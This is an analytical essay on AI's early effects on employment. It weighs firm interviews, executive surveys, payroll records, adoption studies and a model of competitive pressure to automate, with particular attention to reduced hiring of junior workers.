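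Most of the companies that cut hiring expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third of the reductions came from leaving posts empty after people resigned. One company introduced an AI agent to check documents against its approval rules and cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Another decided it no longer needed junior analysts, because its executives could use AI to query the company's databases themselves.

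These companies mostly wanted more output, not lower costs. Among uses with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output, 19% cut costs and 7% directly benefited employees, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the study. About half of the uses that raised output sped up or extended existing work, while the rest improved products or created new ones (Faisal, *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, 2026).

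A growing company can use AI to produce more while hiring less, and normal turnover lets it reduce its need for workers considerably before it has to dismiss anyone. For example, if 15 of a company's 100 employees leave each year and its workload grows by 10%, AI can reduce the number of people it needs to hire without leading to dismissals.

| Rise in output per worker | Staff needed | New hires | Layoffs |
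|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 25 | 0 |
| 10% | 100 | 15 | 0 |
| 25% | 88 | 3 | 0 |
| 40% | 79 | 0 | 6 |

In this example, the company could cut its hiring by almost 90% before laying anyone off. A lack of layoffs is therefore weak evidence that AI is not reducing employment.

Job losses can be even harder to see when the work is outsourced. Huxiu reports that nine of the companies had cut outsourcing in areas such as software development, customer service and legal work. A contractor may well have to lay people off when a client doesn't renew its contract, but many of these contractors were abroad, so the losses would not appear in the client's headcount or in American employment figures.

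The most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising work, as electrifying factories once did. Some companies gave one person a whole process that several people used to share. Others moved staff to the steps that had become bottlenecks, such as reviewing code or making sales decisions. Both keep people in the work, but the first needs fewer of them.

One executive found that employees were hiding the ten hours a week AI saved them because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. Only 1% of the uses with a clear benefit gave employees more rest. If workers expect a faster process to bring more work or a smaller team, it is sensible for them to keep it secret, so managers may be underestimating what AI already does.

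AI could also shift work from one employee to others instead of removing it. At one firm, an employee saved time by using Claude to write seven pages of instructions for the IT team, who then had to spend time working out what they meant. An employer that measures only the sender's output will overestimate the tool's productivity.

Anthropic chose the companies for variety, so the two-thirds figure is not an estimate for American business as a whole. It also interviewed its own customers, who had already decided Claude was worth paying for. Interviewees may have had reasons to play down layoffs, though the interviews were anonymous. The finding on hiring is more credible because it doesn't make Anthropic look good, and Neely notes that other companies say similar things. ServiceNow's finance chief told investors in October that efficiency gains meant "we're able to not hire as many people".

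### Finance chiefs expected small losses

A wider group of companies looks much less affected. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 executives, mostly chief financial officers, in late 2025. Half said AI would not replace any roles or responsibilities, 44% described some replacement and 6% were unsure.

Their answers, weighted to match the American economy, implied that AI would reduce employment in 2026 by about 500,000 jobs, or less than 0.4%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 260,000 to 740,000. Finance and high-skill services accounted for about three-quarters of the expected loss. Companies with at least 500 employees expected AI to cut their workforce by 0.7% on average, while smaller ones expected almost no change.

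| | Smaller companies | Companies with 500 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effect of AI on employment, 2026 | +0.1% | −0.7% |
| Median planned AI spending per employee, 2026 | $357 | $258 |

The second row probably explains much of the first. The median OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day, more than nine times what the median large company in this survey planned to spend per employee in a year. The companies spent mostly on subscriptions, services and training. Giving each employee a chatbot subscription is unlikely to eliminate many jobs, so the survey tells us more about firms that had barely begun to use AI than about firms that had tried replacing people and decided against it.

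The executives reported gains mainly from better products and from reaching or serving customers more effectively. Productivity gains were not reliably linked to cutting labour costs, although the link was somewhat stronger at large companies. This agrees with the interviews, in which companies valued output over savings. This pattern could change as firms run out of easy ways to sell more, or as the tools become able to replace whole roles.

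Baslandze and colleagues asked executives only about the effects of AI, which avoids attributing a recession's effects to AI but relies on executives knowing how much of a change AI caused. Respondents chose from ranges such as a fall of 1% to 5%, so anyone who expected a very small change was recorded as expecting none. The wording may also miss part of the slowdown in hiring, because a finance chief who uses AI instead of hiring ten more clerks could truthfully say that AI has replaced nobody.

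The surveyed executives also expected the share of employees in routine clerical jobs to fall by more than two percentage points by 2028, mostly at large companies. They expected growth in skilled technical jobs to offset part of this decline, but mostly at small companies. A clerk at a large bank can't easily become an engineer at a small manufacturer, so even modest changes in total employment could be hard on the people involved.

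### Which juniors managers would replace

AI might lead employers to hire fewer juniors for at least two reasons. It may make each junior so productive that a firm needs fewer, or it may take over the simple tasks that juniors usually do. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, tried to separate these two effects with an experiment on managers at 1,435 German firms in summer 2026.

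Managers were each asked to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. A random half read that the work was standardised and clearly structured, while the rest read that it needed professional judgment, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving. All of them then rated how willing they would be to use AI instead of hiring an entry-level employee.

Managers who read about the complex work were less willing to use AI, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. If firms wanted fewer juniors only because each one had become more productive, the kind of task should have mattered little. The result supports the idea that managers see AI as a substitute for simple tasks rather than for young people as such. We can't tell whether judgment, context or independence made managers less willing, because the complex description changed all three.

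Managers also thought human oversight was more important for complex work, but only by 0.15 points. One would expect a larger difference if managers wanted AI to handle routine tasks alone, so perhaps many want someone to check even the simple work.

Before the experiment began, the survey asked managers how AI would affect their firm's hiring over the next two years. They expected to hire fewer entry-level workers, as Rost and Stephany had predicted. They also expected a smaller reduction in hiring of experienced workers, whereas Rost and Stephany had predicted an increase, reasoning that firms would need more experts to supervise AI. At these firms, experience seems to offer workers some protection without increasing demand for them.

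These are answers about imagined vacancies, and choosing a number on a questionnaire costs nothing. The respondents were at least the right people to ask, since in an earlier round of the survey about 73% were chief executives or board members. Two-thirds used AI at least several times a week. The sample includes more large firms than the German economy does. (Whether hiring has actually fallen more for juniors is a matter for payroll and job-posting data.)

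A task can also cross Rost and Stephany's line. Drafting a legal document used to take some judgment, and AI now does part of it. Huxiu reports that law firms in Anthropic's study have junior lawyers review AI drafts alongside senior lawyers, so that the juniors still learn what a good document looks like. But the firms then pay two people for a review that one could do, and they will be tempted to save the junior's salary.

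### From doing the work to supervising it

When firms keep workers, the job often becomes overseeing software. For *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) studied more than twenty companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. Some customer service representatives no longer talked to customers themselves and instead oversaw customers' conversations with a bot. Armstrong and Shah compare them to machinists who once operated a mill by hand and now watch it follow a computer program.

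The companies mostly used AI to speed up simple chores that kept workers from more valuable work, to predict what several in-house experts would say so that nobody had to consult them all, or to help novices in an unfamiliar field. Predicting experts' answers could reduce demand for the experts whose past work the AI draws on, even though the person asking the question sees it as help.

Supervising machines can be a good job or a dull one. Nuclear plant operators are well paid and have interesting work, while people who watch over factory machines often earn less. Armstrong and Shah saw the same range in jobs supervising AI, from tedious checking of generated text to skilled troubleshooting. They conclude that employers have a lot of freedom to choose which kind they create.

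Companies do have that freedom, in that similar ones made different choices. But the study followed large companies in the early stages of adoption, when few had put much under agents' control, and it could not show whether the more generous choices will last once rivals have copied the technology. Its funders included Google, which sells AI and presumably wants customers to believe it can improve jobs. The most mature projects often needed advice and support from people who already knew the work, which favours keeping experienced staff for a while.

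### Three companies that seemed to change their minds

The best-known stories of companies that replaced people with automation and then reconsidered come from customer service. These stories usually leave out how much of the automation the companies kept.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. This was two-thirds of its customer-service chats and, by Klarna's estimate, the work of 700 full-time staff. The company said customers got their problems solved in under two minutes, down from 11. Its staffing estimate implies that each worker would handle about 3,300 conversations a month, or more than 150 every working day, so many of them would probably have taken little of a worker's time.

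In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again, starting with a small pilot for remote workers with flexible hours, and promised customers they could always reach a human. Many commentators took this as proof that replacing people with AI had failed.

But Klarna kept using the assistant. In its November 2025 results, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million. Klarna was also gaining customers, so these figures do not show that AI was handling a larger share of the chats, but the company had not gone back to its old support desk. It had learned that some conversations were worth assigning to a person, which the three-way cost test would predict if errors in those conversations are expensive. Both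 announcements also suited the company. The first presented Klarna as a leader in AI while it prepared to list on the stock market, and the second reassured its customers.

Salesforce made a larger cut. Marc Benioff, its chief executive, said in a 2025 podcast interview that the company had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents meant it needed fewer people. Salesforce said it was getting fewer support cases, no longer had to refill some support jobs, and had moved hundreds of employees to departments such as sales. Its statement did not account for the rest of the roughly 4,000 jobs. Salesforce sells these agents under the name Agentforce, so using them for its own support also advertises the product.

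The Information reported in December 2025 that Salesforce executives had become less confident in language models and were building more fixed rules into Agentforce, the company's agent software, so that it would follow the same steps every time. This is evidence that a language model alone was too unpredictable for some support work, but not that Salesforce needed its former staff back, because rules that make the software more reliable also remove a reason to have someone check it.

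Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a plan to cut 45 call-centre jobs. It announced the cuts in July 2025 after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant, and let the workers keep them.

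The bank had misjudged how many people it needed, which is easy to do when demand changes just as a new tool arrives. The bot may still have handled its calls well. A bank that makes the same calculation with a better bot, or in a quieter month, might be right that it needs 45 fewer people. The three companies also made these decisions with AI from 2025 or earlier, so their complaints about quality are weak evidence about the agents on sale in late 2026.

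Workers at Commonwealth Bank could challenge the redundancies because the bank had to announce them and their union could dispute its figures. Neely points out that a hiring freeze needs no announcement or consultation. If the bank had left 45 jobs empty as people resigned, there would have been no redundancies to reverse, even if its estimate of call volume had been just as wrong.

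## What has happened to jobs and hiring

Hiring freezes show up in payroll records even when companies don't announce them. The most closely watched records come from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million people in the United States. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used them in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* to track between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They found no general loss of jobs to AI. But in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in other occupations.

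### A gap among workers in their early twenties

The study mainly measures AI exposure using GPT-4's ratings of how much a language model could help with each task in an occupation. It sorts occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, while employment in the most exposed group of occupations grew by about 4%.

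Among 22-to-25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The shortfall comes from comparing the two:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%

The gap doesn't measure how many jobs were lost, because it can grow even if nobody ends up out of work. A young person who fails to find an exposed job and takes a less exposed one lowers employment in the first group and raises it in the second. About 57% of these young workers were in the two most exposed groups of jobs in November 2022. Losses in those two groups reduced the age group's total employment by about six percentage points, and growth in the other groups added back about four. The total therefore fell by only 2%, though employment grew in every older age group.

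By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it has kept widening. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers comes from less hiring, as the employers' own accounts suggest. Separations (resignations and dismissals) became less common after 2022, falling at least as much among young workers in exposed occupations as among other young workers.

Base pay has barely diverged. Autor and Thompson's theory allows for this if the effects of losing easy tasks and losing expert ones cancel out. Employers may also be slow to change salaries. The records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the well-paid occupations that AI affects.

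### Declines where people use AI to automate

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tested whether the kind of use matters, using Anthropic's classification of Claude conversations as automation or augmentation. They estimated how an occupation's employment growth varied with three measures at once: its overall use of Claude, its automation share and its augmentation share, which they call complementary use.

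| Age | Automation, March 2025 data | Complementary use, March 2025 data | Automation, later data | Complementary use, later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 | +1.6* | −8.4 | −1.0* |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | +1.0* | −4.1 | −0.2* |
| 41–49 | −0.8* | +2.4 | −0.8* | +2.4 |

(Percentage-point difference in employment growth for an occupation one standard deviation higher on each measure. An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

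The link between automation and fewer young workers still holds with later data, which pools three releases and adds requests from companies' own software. This is a fairly demanding test because such requests tend to look automated anyway.

The other half of the finding, that employment holds up where AI assists workers, has weaker support. For young workers, complementary use predicts neither growth nor decline in employment, and the estimate turns slightly negative in the later data. Only workers in their forties and older do better in occupations with more complementary use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the pattern in the later data "mixed".

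The usage data also come from Claude's users, who may not work for the firms in the payroll sample. Even the March 2025 release came more than two years into the period. If an occupation had already lost its juniors for some other reason, the remaining staff might have started giving Claude the work that juniors used to do, and automation would then be partly a result of the decline. One piece of evidence against this explanation is that young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell most, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most.

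The researchers suggest that AI is good at codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals, and worse at tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. New graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, but this link is no longer significant once the researchers account for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. The link between tacit knowledge and job growth for experienced workers remains significant after the same adjustment.

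### How much of the gap is due to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. They tested several rival explanations for a related finding, that employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed group.

| Adjustment | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
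| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 points |

The rise in interest rates in 2022 therefore explains very little of the gap. Neither does the slump in technology hiring, because the gap remains when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded. The role of remote work is more disputed. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) describes hiring data in which the effect of AI exposure shrinks sharply, often becoming undetectable, after controlling for remote work. The payroll researchers reproduced that analysis as closely as they could with ADP's records and still found an effect. The results may differ because *Execution and Evaluation* used online profiles and job postings instead of payroll records.

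Education is the most serious rival explanation for the gap. Adjusting for it halves the gap. In a second sample, which goes back only to 2021, the adjustment cuts the gap from 19 points to 6, too small to distinguish from zero. The adjusted figures are better if something other than AI hurt recent graduates, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, adjusting for degrees removes part of AI's effect from the estimate.

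Young people's employment in exposed occupations was also falling relative to other occupations before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. It rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed group during the pandemic, peaked in mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30 points. The pandemic gain was gone by November 2022. If employment had only been returning to normal, the decline should have stopped then, but it continued for more than three years.

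The gap is much smaller in national surveys. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 points in ADP's records but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it was indistinguishable from zero. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services (23 and 21 points) but different ones in education, health and public administration. Part of the difference comes from changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey, but young people may also have found exposed jobs at employers outside ADP's sample. The 19% figure should therefore not be applied to the whole country.

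The main estimates in earlier versions of the study controlled for firm-wide changes, such as a hiring freeze. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which summarizes the revision, reports that these estimates still point in the same direction but are now more sensitive to how the analysis is set up.

### Reading exposure to agents from share prices

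ADP's records do not identify firms, so researchers cannot use them to check which employers adopted AI. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses share prices to infer how exposed each listed company was to AI agents, then checks whether the more exposed companies advertised fewer jobs.

Borri and his co-authors took their data on AI use from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's AI use, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that models process. The researchers counted a response as agent use if it ended with the model calling a tool, for example to run code or read a file. Agent use rose from 8.5% of OpenRouter's tokens in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later.

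For each company, they then used 26 weeks of data to estimate

weekly share return = a + b × growth in agent use + c × return on the whole market + error

The company's exposure, b, is high if its shares tend to do better than the market's performance would predict in weeks when agent use grows quickly. This measure assumes that investors together know a great deal about how agents might affect a company, and that their trades reveal it.

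A company with exposure to agents one standard deviation higher had 2.1% lower growth in job postings over the next six months and 3.2% lower over nine. Exposure to AI use in general, estimated in a similar way, didn't predict growth in job postings once the researchers included exposure to agents. But general exposure by itself did predict fewer postings after nine months, and the two measures overlap a lot, so the difference between them is less clear than these results suggest.

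This measure can mislead because share prices react to many things besides agent use. If investors learned that a company planned to cut staff and bid up its shares in the same weeks that agent use was growing, the company would look exposed to agents, and a later fall in its job postings would look like an effect of agents. Random noise in b is less of a worry because it would tend to hide a real link.

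Borri and colleagues held each company's exposure at its level just before 29 September 2025, when Anthropic released version 2.0 of its coding agent, Claude Code. Before then, growth in job postings had not differed significantly between companies with high and low exposure. Over the following six months, postings grew 4.7% less for each additional standard deviation of exposure, or 4.2% less after allowing for exposure to AI in general.

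| Type of posting | Difference in growth over six months |
|---|---|
| Senior | −0.4%* |
| Not senior | −4.5% |
| Six or more years' experience | +1.5%* |
| Up to five years' experience | −4.9% |

(An asterisk again means indistinguishable from zero. The estimates allow for exposure to AI in general.)

"Not senior" includes many people in mid-career. When the researchers compared junior postings with all the rest, both had fallen by similar amounts. The evidence that seniority protects workers is therefore clearer than the evidence that beginners are especially affected.

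Two details fit poorly with the idea that agents took over the work. The fall was largest at health companies and close to zero in technology and telecoms, although coding is one of the main uses of agents. The fall was also not steeper by a statistically significant amount in the occupations whose tasks AI can do best. Technology companies may have been hiring people to build AI products while they cut other jobs, which would explain the first detail but not the second. Another event after September 2025 that hit highly exposed companies harder than others in the same industry could also have produced the result. The study suggests that agents and other kinds of AI may affect hiring differently, which older data could not have shown.

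### Adopting firms that shrank and adopting firms that grew

Exposure measures give every employer of bookkeepers the same score, whether or not it has bought AI. Adoption studies track which firms use AI, but their results differ even on the direction of the effect on jobs.

Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger classed firms as generative AI adopters if they had advertised for people to integrate it into the business. *Execution and Evaluation* reports that junior employment at these firms fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters of early 2023. Slower hiring caused the decline, and the trend in senior employment did not change.

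*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) found growth instead. Ramp, which handles companies' card payments and bills, can see when a company starts paying for AI. The researchers, who work for Ramp and the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, matched these payments to employment histories from online profiles for 21,559 American firms. They grouped the firms that adopted AI by how much each spent on it per employee in the first three months.

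| | Light spenders | Heavy spenders |
|---|---|---|
| AI spending per employee, monthly | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Average number of employees before adoption | 193 | 27 |
| Change in headcount over two years | no clear change | +10.2% |
| Change in entry-level headcount | no clear change | +12.0% |

Among firms that spent heavily on AI, even customer service employment grew, by about 6%. This is the best evidence that a firm can use a lot of AI and still employ more people, including beginners.

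This finding is much weaker evidence that AI caused the growth. A firm with 27 employees that spends $33.67 a month on AI for each pays about $900 a month in total. A 10.2% rise in headcount would add nearly three people, whose wages would be many times the AI bill. By 18 months after adoption, the estimated gain in headcount is about 32%. AI might have opened up a new line of business, but a small company that has just raised money and plans to double in size will probably also buy AI subscriptions for everyone.

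Because growing firms adopt AI first, the researchers compared adopters with firms that would adopt later and spend at a similar rate. This removes differences between firms that adopt and firms that never do, but the comparison is still biased if firms tend to adopt just as they start to expand. For heavy spenders, headcount already differed significantly in 3 of the 11 months checked before adoption.

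The light spenders get less attention, although there are more than twice as many of them and they are much larger. Their total headcount hardly changed, but the entry-level share of their staff fell by half a percentage point and the customer-service share by about a quarter of a point. These changes are small and in the direction we would expect from the payroll data.

### When a coding assistant arrived by appointment

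A firm's adoption of AI is better evidence of how AI affects hiring when the timing is unrelated to the firm's hiring plans. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) finds such timing in the contract schedules of 5,414 large firms. All of them were already paying GitHub to store and manage their code when it launched the business version of its Copilot assistant in January 2023.

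At large firms, lawyers, security staff and buyers have to approve new software, and getting them together takes effort. Each firm already had a date for reviewing its GitHub contract, set before Copilot went on sale, and could easily consider Copilot at the same review. Firms with early reviews therefore tended to adopt Copilot sooner than firms with late ones. The firms with early reviews were somewhat larger but otherwise looked much the same.

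A year after the review, adoption was 19 percentage points higher than at firms still waiting for theirs, and monthly hiring of technical staff was 7.6% lower. If reviews affected hiring only through Copilot, the whole fall must have come from the fifth or so of firms that adopted because of the review. Scaling up gives a fall of about 34% at those firms, or 29% when the researchers used quarterly data. The scaled-up figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. The 7.6% is more reliable. (Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.)

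Contract reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and reviews after it had no effect on the hiring of accountants. This is evidence against the possibility that firms review contracts and cut hiring at the same time because they are setting budgets.

The fall was concentrated among juniors in jobs that consist largely of writing code. Hiring of junior software engineers dropped by roughly 40% at the firms that adopted AI because of a review, while hiring of experienced engineers didn't change. Junior hiring held up in technical roles with less coding, such as systems engineering. Separations did not rise.

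Copilot in those years mostly suggested code and answered questions, so it was an assistant by almost any definition. In the experiments described earlier, junior programmers gained the most from it. Yet firms that bought it hired fewer of them. Raymond and Dillon break down the number of workers that a firm needs in any group, such as junior software engineers, like this:

workers needed = total work × the group's share of it ÷ output per worker

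If software becomes cheaper, firms may want more of it, but that would raise demand for both juniors and seniors. When junior hiring falls and senior hiring does not, either output per worker has risen more for juniors than for seniors, or some of the juniors' work has moved to other people, or both. An experienced engineer with Copilot can write a routine function in the time it would take to explain it to a junior. The tool assists the engineer and in effect replaces the junior whom the firm doesn't hire.

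This is the clearest evidence against the idea that employment holds up wherever AI assists workers. It fits the payroll data better than it first appears, because in that data assistive use of AI helped experienced workers but had no detectable effect on young ones.

### One group of firms, two opposite answers

The Copilot data also show how easily studies of adoption can go wrong. Raymond and Dillon repeated their analysis using two more common methods.

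| Comparison | Technical hiring | Technical headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters before and after they adopted | −5.1% | +1.8% |
| Adopters and non-adopters, before and after ChatGPT | −10.1% | +6.7% |
| Firms with earlier and later contract reviews | −7.6% | −1.6%, indistinguishable from zero |

(The last row gives the effect of a review, which led only about a fifth of firms to adopt, so its size is not comparable with the others.)

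A researcher using either of the first two methods could report that AI cuts hiring or that AI creates jobs, depending on whether they measured hiring or headcount. Firms that later adopted Copilot had hired heavily in 2021. They still had those employees in 2023, so their headcount looked high, but their hiring looked low because it had fallen from an unusual peak. Both patterns could have appeared without AI. Technical hiring across the sample began to fall in March 2022, ten months before the business version of Copilot went on sale, and Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the drop after 2022 to wider conditions.

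The same problem could affect the other two adoption studies. The firms that advertised for AI specialists in 2023 may have been slowing their hiring after the same boom, and the small firms that spent heavily on AI may have been at the start of a hiring boom.

A fall in hiring takes a long time to show in headcount. The average firm in the Copilot study had 823 technical employees and hired about 18 a month. A 7.6% cut in hiring means 16 fewer hires over a year, or 2% of the technical staff. A study of total headcount could easily miss that, and a study of layoffs would not detect it. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found no large fall in headcount at America's biggest listed companies up to 2025, but it raises the possibility of such a lag.

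Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite unemployment claims in California that suggest more layoffs among graduates in occupations exposed to AI. But Till von Wachter, one of the economists behind that work, told Fortune that how far AI drives layoffs has been "notoriously hard to pin down" (*AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up*, 2026).

### Graduates who find other work

If firms have cut junior hiring this much, we might expect more graduates to be unemployed. Fairlie and Wu (2026) checked this in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, using the US government's monthly household survey. They focused on June to August 2026 because graduates' unemployment rate always rises by nearly two percentage points in summer, when a new class starts looking for work.

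Fairlie and Wu found no unusual rise in unemployment among young graduates in 2026 compared with the previous four summers. They also found no statistically significant worsening for graduates aged 22 to 25 relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Official unemployment leaves out anyone who hasn't looked for work in the past four weeks, so they also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching. Including this group added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

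The survey and the payroll study can both be right, because the survey measures unemployment and the payroll study measures employment by occupation. Suppose 60 of 100 graduates would normally go into exposed occupations, but ten of them take other jobs instead. Young people's employment in exposed occupations falls by 17%, and unemployment doesn't change. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a shop counts as employed in the survey. In ADP's records, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the decline in young people's employment in exposed ones.

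Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers because they thought 2026 might be the first year in which enough employers used AI for the effects to show. If AI was already hurting graduates in 2024 and 2025, those years are a poor baseline. The household survey is also small once divided by age and education, so it could miss a modest effect.

Other evidence supports the calmer view. Martha Gimbel and co-authors at the Budget Lab at Yale found in 2025 that exposed occupations had not seen widespread job losses, which agrees with the payroll study's results for workers of all ages. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, reports that postings for software developers have grown faster over the past year than those for other occupations. Postings could grow even if juniors are losing out, as Anthropic's own hiring shows. *The Capability Transfer*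 (2026) reports that the European Central Bank attributes Europe's weak job market to the business cycle, and quotes the OECD's view that the role of language models in young people's difficulties "appears to be limited".

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that large language models had only small effects on the labor market in Denmark. Because they studied adoption, their work avoids the main weakness of exposure scores. But it is limited evidence about AI in late 2026, because agents had hardly begun to spread at the time of the study.

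Exposure scores also differ from one another, so a study's result could depend on which one it uses. Gimbel and co-authors compared seven scores in 2026 and found that computer programmers rank in the 99th percentile of occupations on one and the 88th on another, as Kharazian and colleagues note. The payroll result does not seem to depend on the choice of score, because young people's employment in the most exposed group fell by 10% to 13% on each of five alternative measures.

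### What timing can and cannot explain

To some extent, the studies with small effects came too early. The Copilot study ends in June 2025 and Ramp's data in February 2026, when agents handled less than half of the tokens on OpenRouter. Neither measures what happens once a firm hands whole tasks to agents.

But the timing also casts doubt on AI as the cause. The gap among young workers began to open soon after ChatGPT's release, when models were far weaker than they are now. Fairlie and Wu quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who argues that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do any of the jobs firms were cutting. If he is right, something else must explain the first three years of the decline.

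One reply is that a firm that expects AI to do junior work in two years may stop hiring juniors today. Raymond and Dillon say they cannot separate such expectations from gains that firms had already made. Another reply is that AI didn't have to do a whole job to reduce hiring. Copilot couldn't replace a junior engineer in 2023, but it could save enough of a senior engineer's time that the team needed one fewer junior. If expectations caused part of the decline, that part could reverse, because managers who expected too much could start hiring again. Time savings give managers no such reason to resume hiring, and better models would increase those savings.

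Studies of individual firms cannot be added up to give a national total. If a graduate turned away by a large firm finds a job at a small one, the loss at adopting firms overstates the national loss. If some of the 10.2% gain at Ramp's heavy spenders came from customers they took from rivals, it overstates the national gain too.

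## Whether competition between firms favours automation

A firm might want to keep people in a task and find that it can't afford to, because its rivals don't. The argument has three premises:

1. AI alone costs less than a person with AI.
2. Firms that use AI alone pass the saving on in lower prices.
3. Customers then leave the firms that keep people.

If all three premises hold, a firm that keeps its workers has to copy its rivals or shrink, whatever its managers prefer. Each premise holds in only some markets.

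### Costs, prices and customers

Whether AI alone is cheaper depends on the task, as the three-way cost test showed. The pressure on a firm to automate also depends on how much of its total cost the task makes up. In the earlier example with the better AI, a ticket cost $3.20 with a person and $2.90 without, a saving of 9%. A contractor that sells only resolved tickets would struggle against a rival with 9% lower costs. A retailer that spends 2% of its budget on support would save less than 0.2% of its costs, so it could keep its support workers for years without customers noticing.

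Firms don't always pass on what they save by automating. If only one firm automates, it can charge slightly less than its rivals and keep most of the saving. Once several firms rent the same AI, they can undercut one another until customers get most of the saving, unless the AI's developer raises its prices first.

There is little direct evidence on how much customers have gained so far. Finance chiefs surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues said AI had raised labour productivity by an average of 1.8% in 2025, but the changes in revenue and headcount they attributed to AI implied gains of only about 0.4% to 0.8%, depending on the sector. The researchers think the gap probably reflects delays and improvements in quality that revenue doesn't yet capture. Price cuts could also explain some of it, because they limit growth in revenue per worker even when each worker produces more.

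A firm that keeps human workers will lose customers only if those customers think its service isn't worth the extra cost. Suppose, as before, that each error on a ticket costs $40, of which customers bear $15.

| | Firm's cost per ticket | Customer's loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with AI | $2.75 | $0.45 | $3.20 |
| Weaker AI alone | $2.50 | $1.20 | $3.70 |
| Better AI alone | $2.00 | $0.90 | $2.90 |

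If firms charge what a ticket costs them, the weaker AI alone is 25 cents cheaper per ticket than a person with AI, but its errors cost the customer 75 cents more. Customers who know the error rates will pay extra for the person with AI, while those who see only the prices will choose the weaker AI and end up 50 cents worse off per ticket. With the better AI, both kinds of customer should choose AI alone.

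Competition favours whatever looks cheapest to customers. It can keep people doing a task if customers can judge quality, or if a guarantee makes the firm pay for its mistakes.

### When one firm's wages are another firm's sales

The argument so far treats customers' spending as fixed, but customers spend out of their wages, so if every firm replaces its staff, they may all lose sales. Banerjee and Wang model a region where replacing staff can leave every firm worse off. They have in mind businesses such as law practices and design studios, whose staff spend part of their pay at other local firms.

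Every firm in the model already uses AI, and chooses whether to keep its full team or let the AI take over part of the team's work. The team improves the service, so the firm can charge more and pays a smaller share of its sales to the AI's developer. However, salaries are a fixed cost, while AI fees rise and fall with orders. A team therefore pays off in a busy market but not in a quiet one:

gain from keeping the full team = extra margin × sales − payroll saved by automating

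Here is an invented example with 100 firms. A full team costs $1 million a year, and automation would remove half of it. AI fees are 10% of sales at a firm with a full team and 30% at an automated one, so the team's extra margin is 20% of sales. Each firm sells $2.1 million of services to clients outside the region, and workers spend half their wages at the local firms. The owners live elsewhere.

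| What the other firms do | Sales per firm | Profit with a full team | Profit if automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their teams | $2,600,000 | $1,340,000 | $1,320,000 |
| Automate | $2,350,000 | $1,115,000 | $1,145,000 |

A firm earns $20,000 more by keeping its team than by automating if the other firms keep theirs, but $30,000 less if the others automate. Two outcomes are therefore stable: all firms keep their teams, or all automate. Every firm earns $195,000 more when they all keep their teams than when they all automate. Banerjee and Wang call this a "reverse big push". In the original big-push theory, factories become profitable only if many open together, because each factory's wages create customers for the others.

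In the example, the tipping point is 60 firms. A firm raises its current profit by rebuilding its team if more than 60 firms have full teams, and by automating if fewer do. Firms that look further ahead also have to guess what the others will do. From the same starting point, they may rebuild their teams because they expect the market to grow, or automate because they expect it to shrink.

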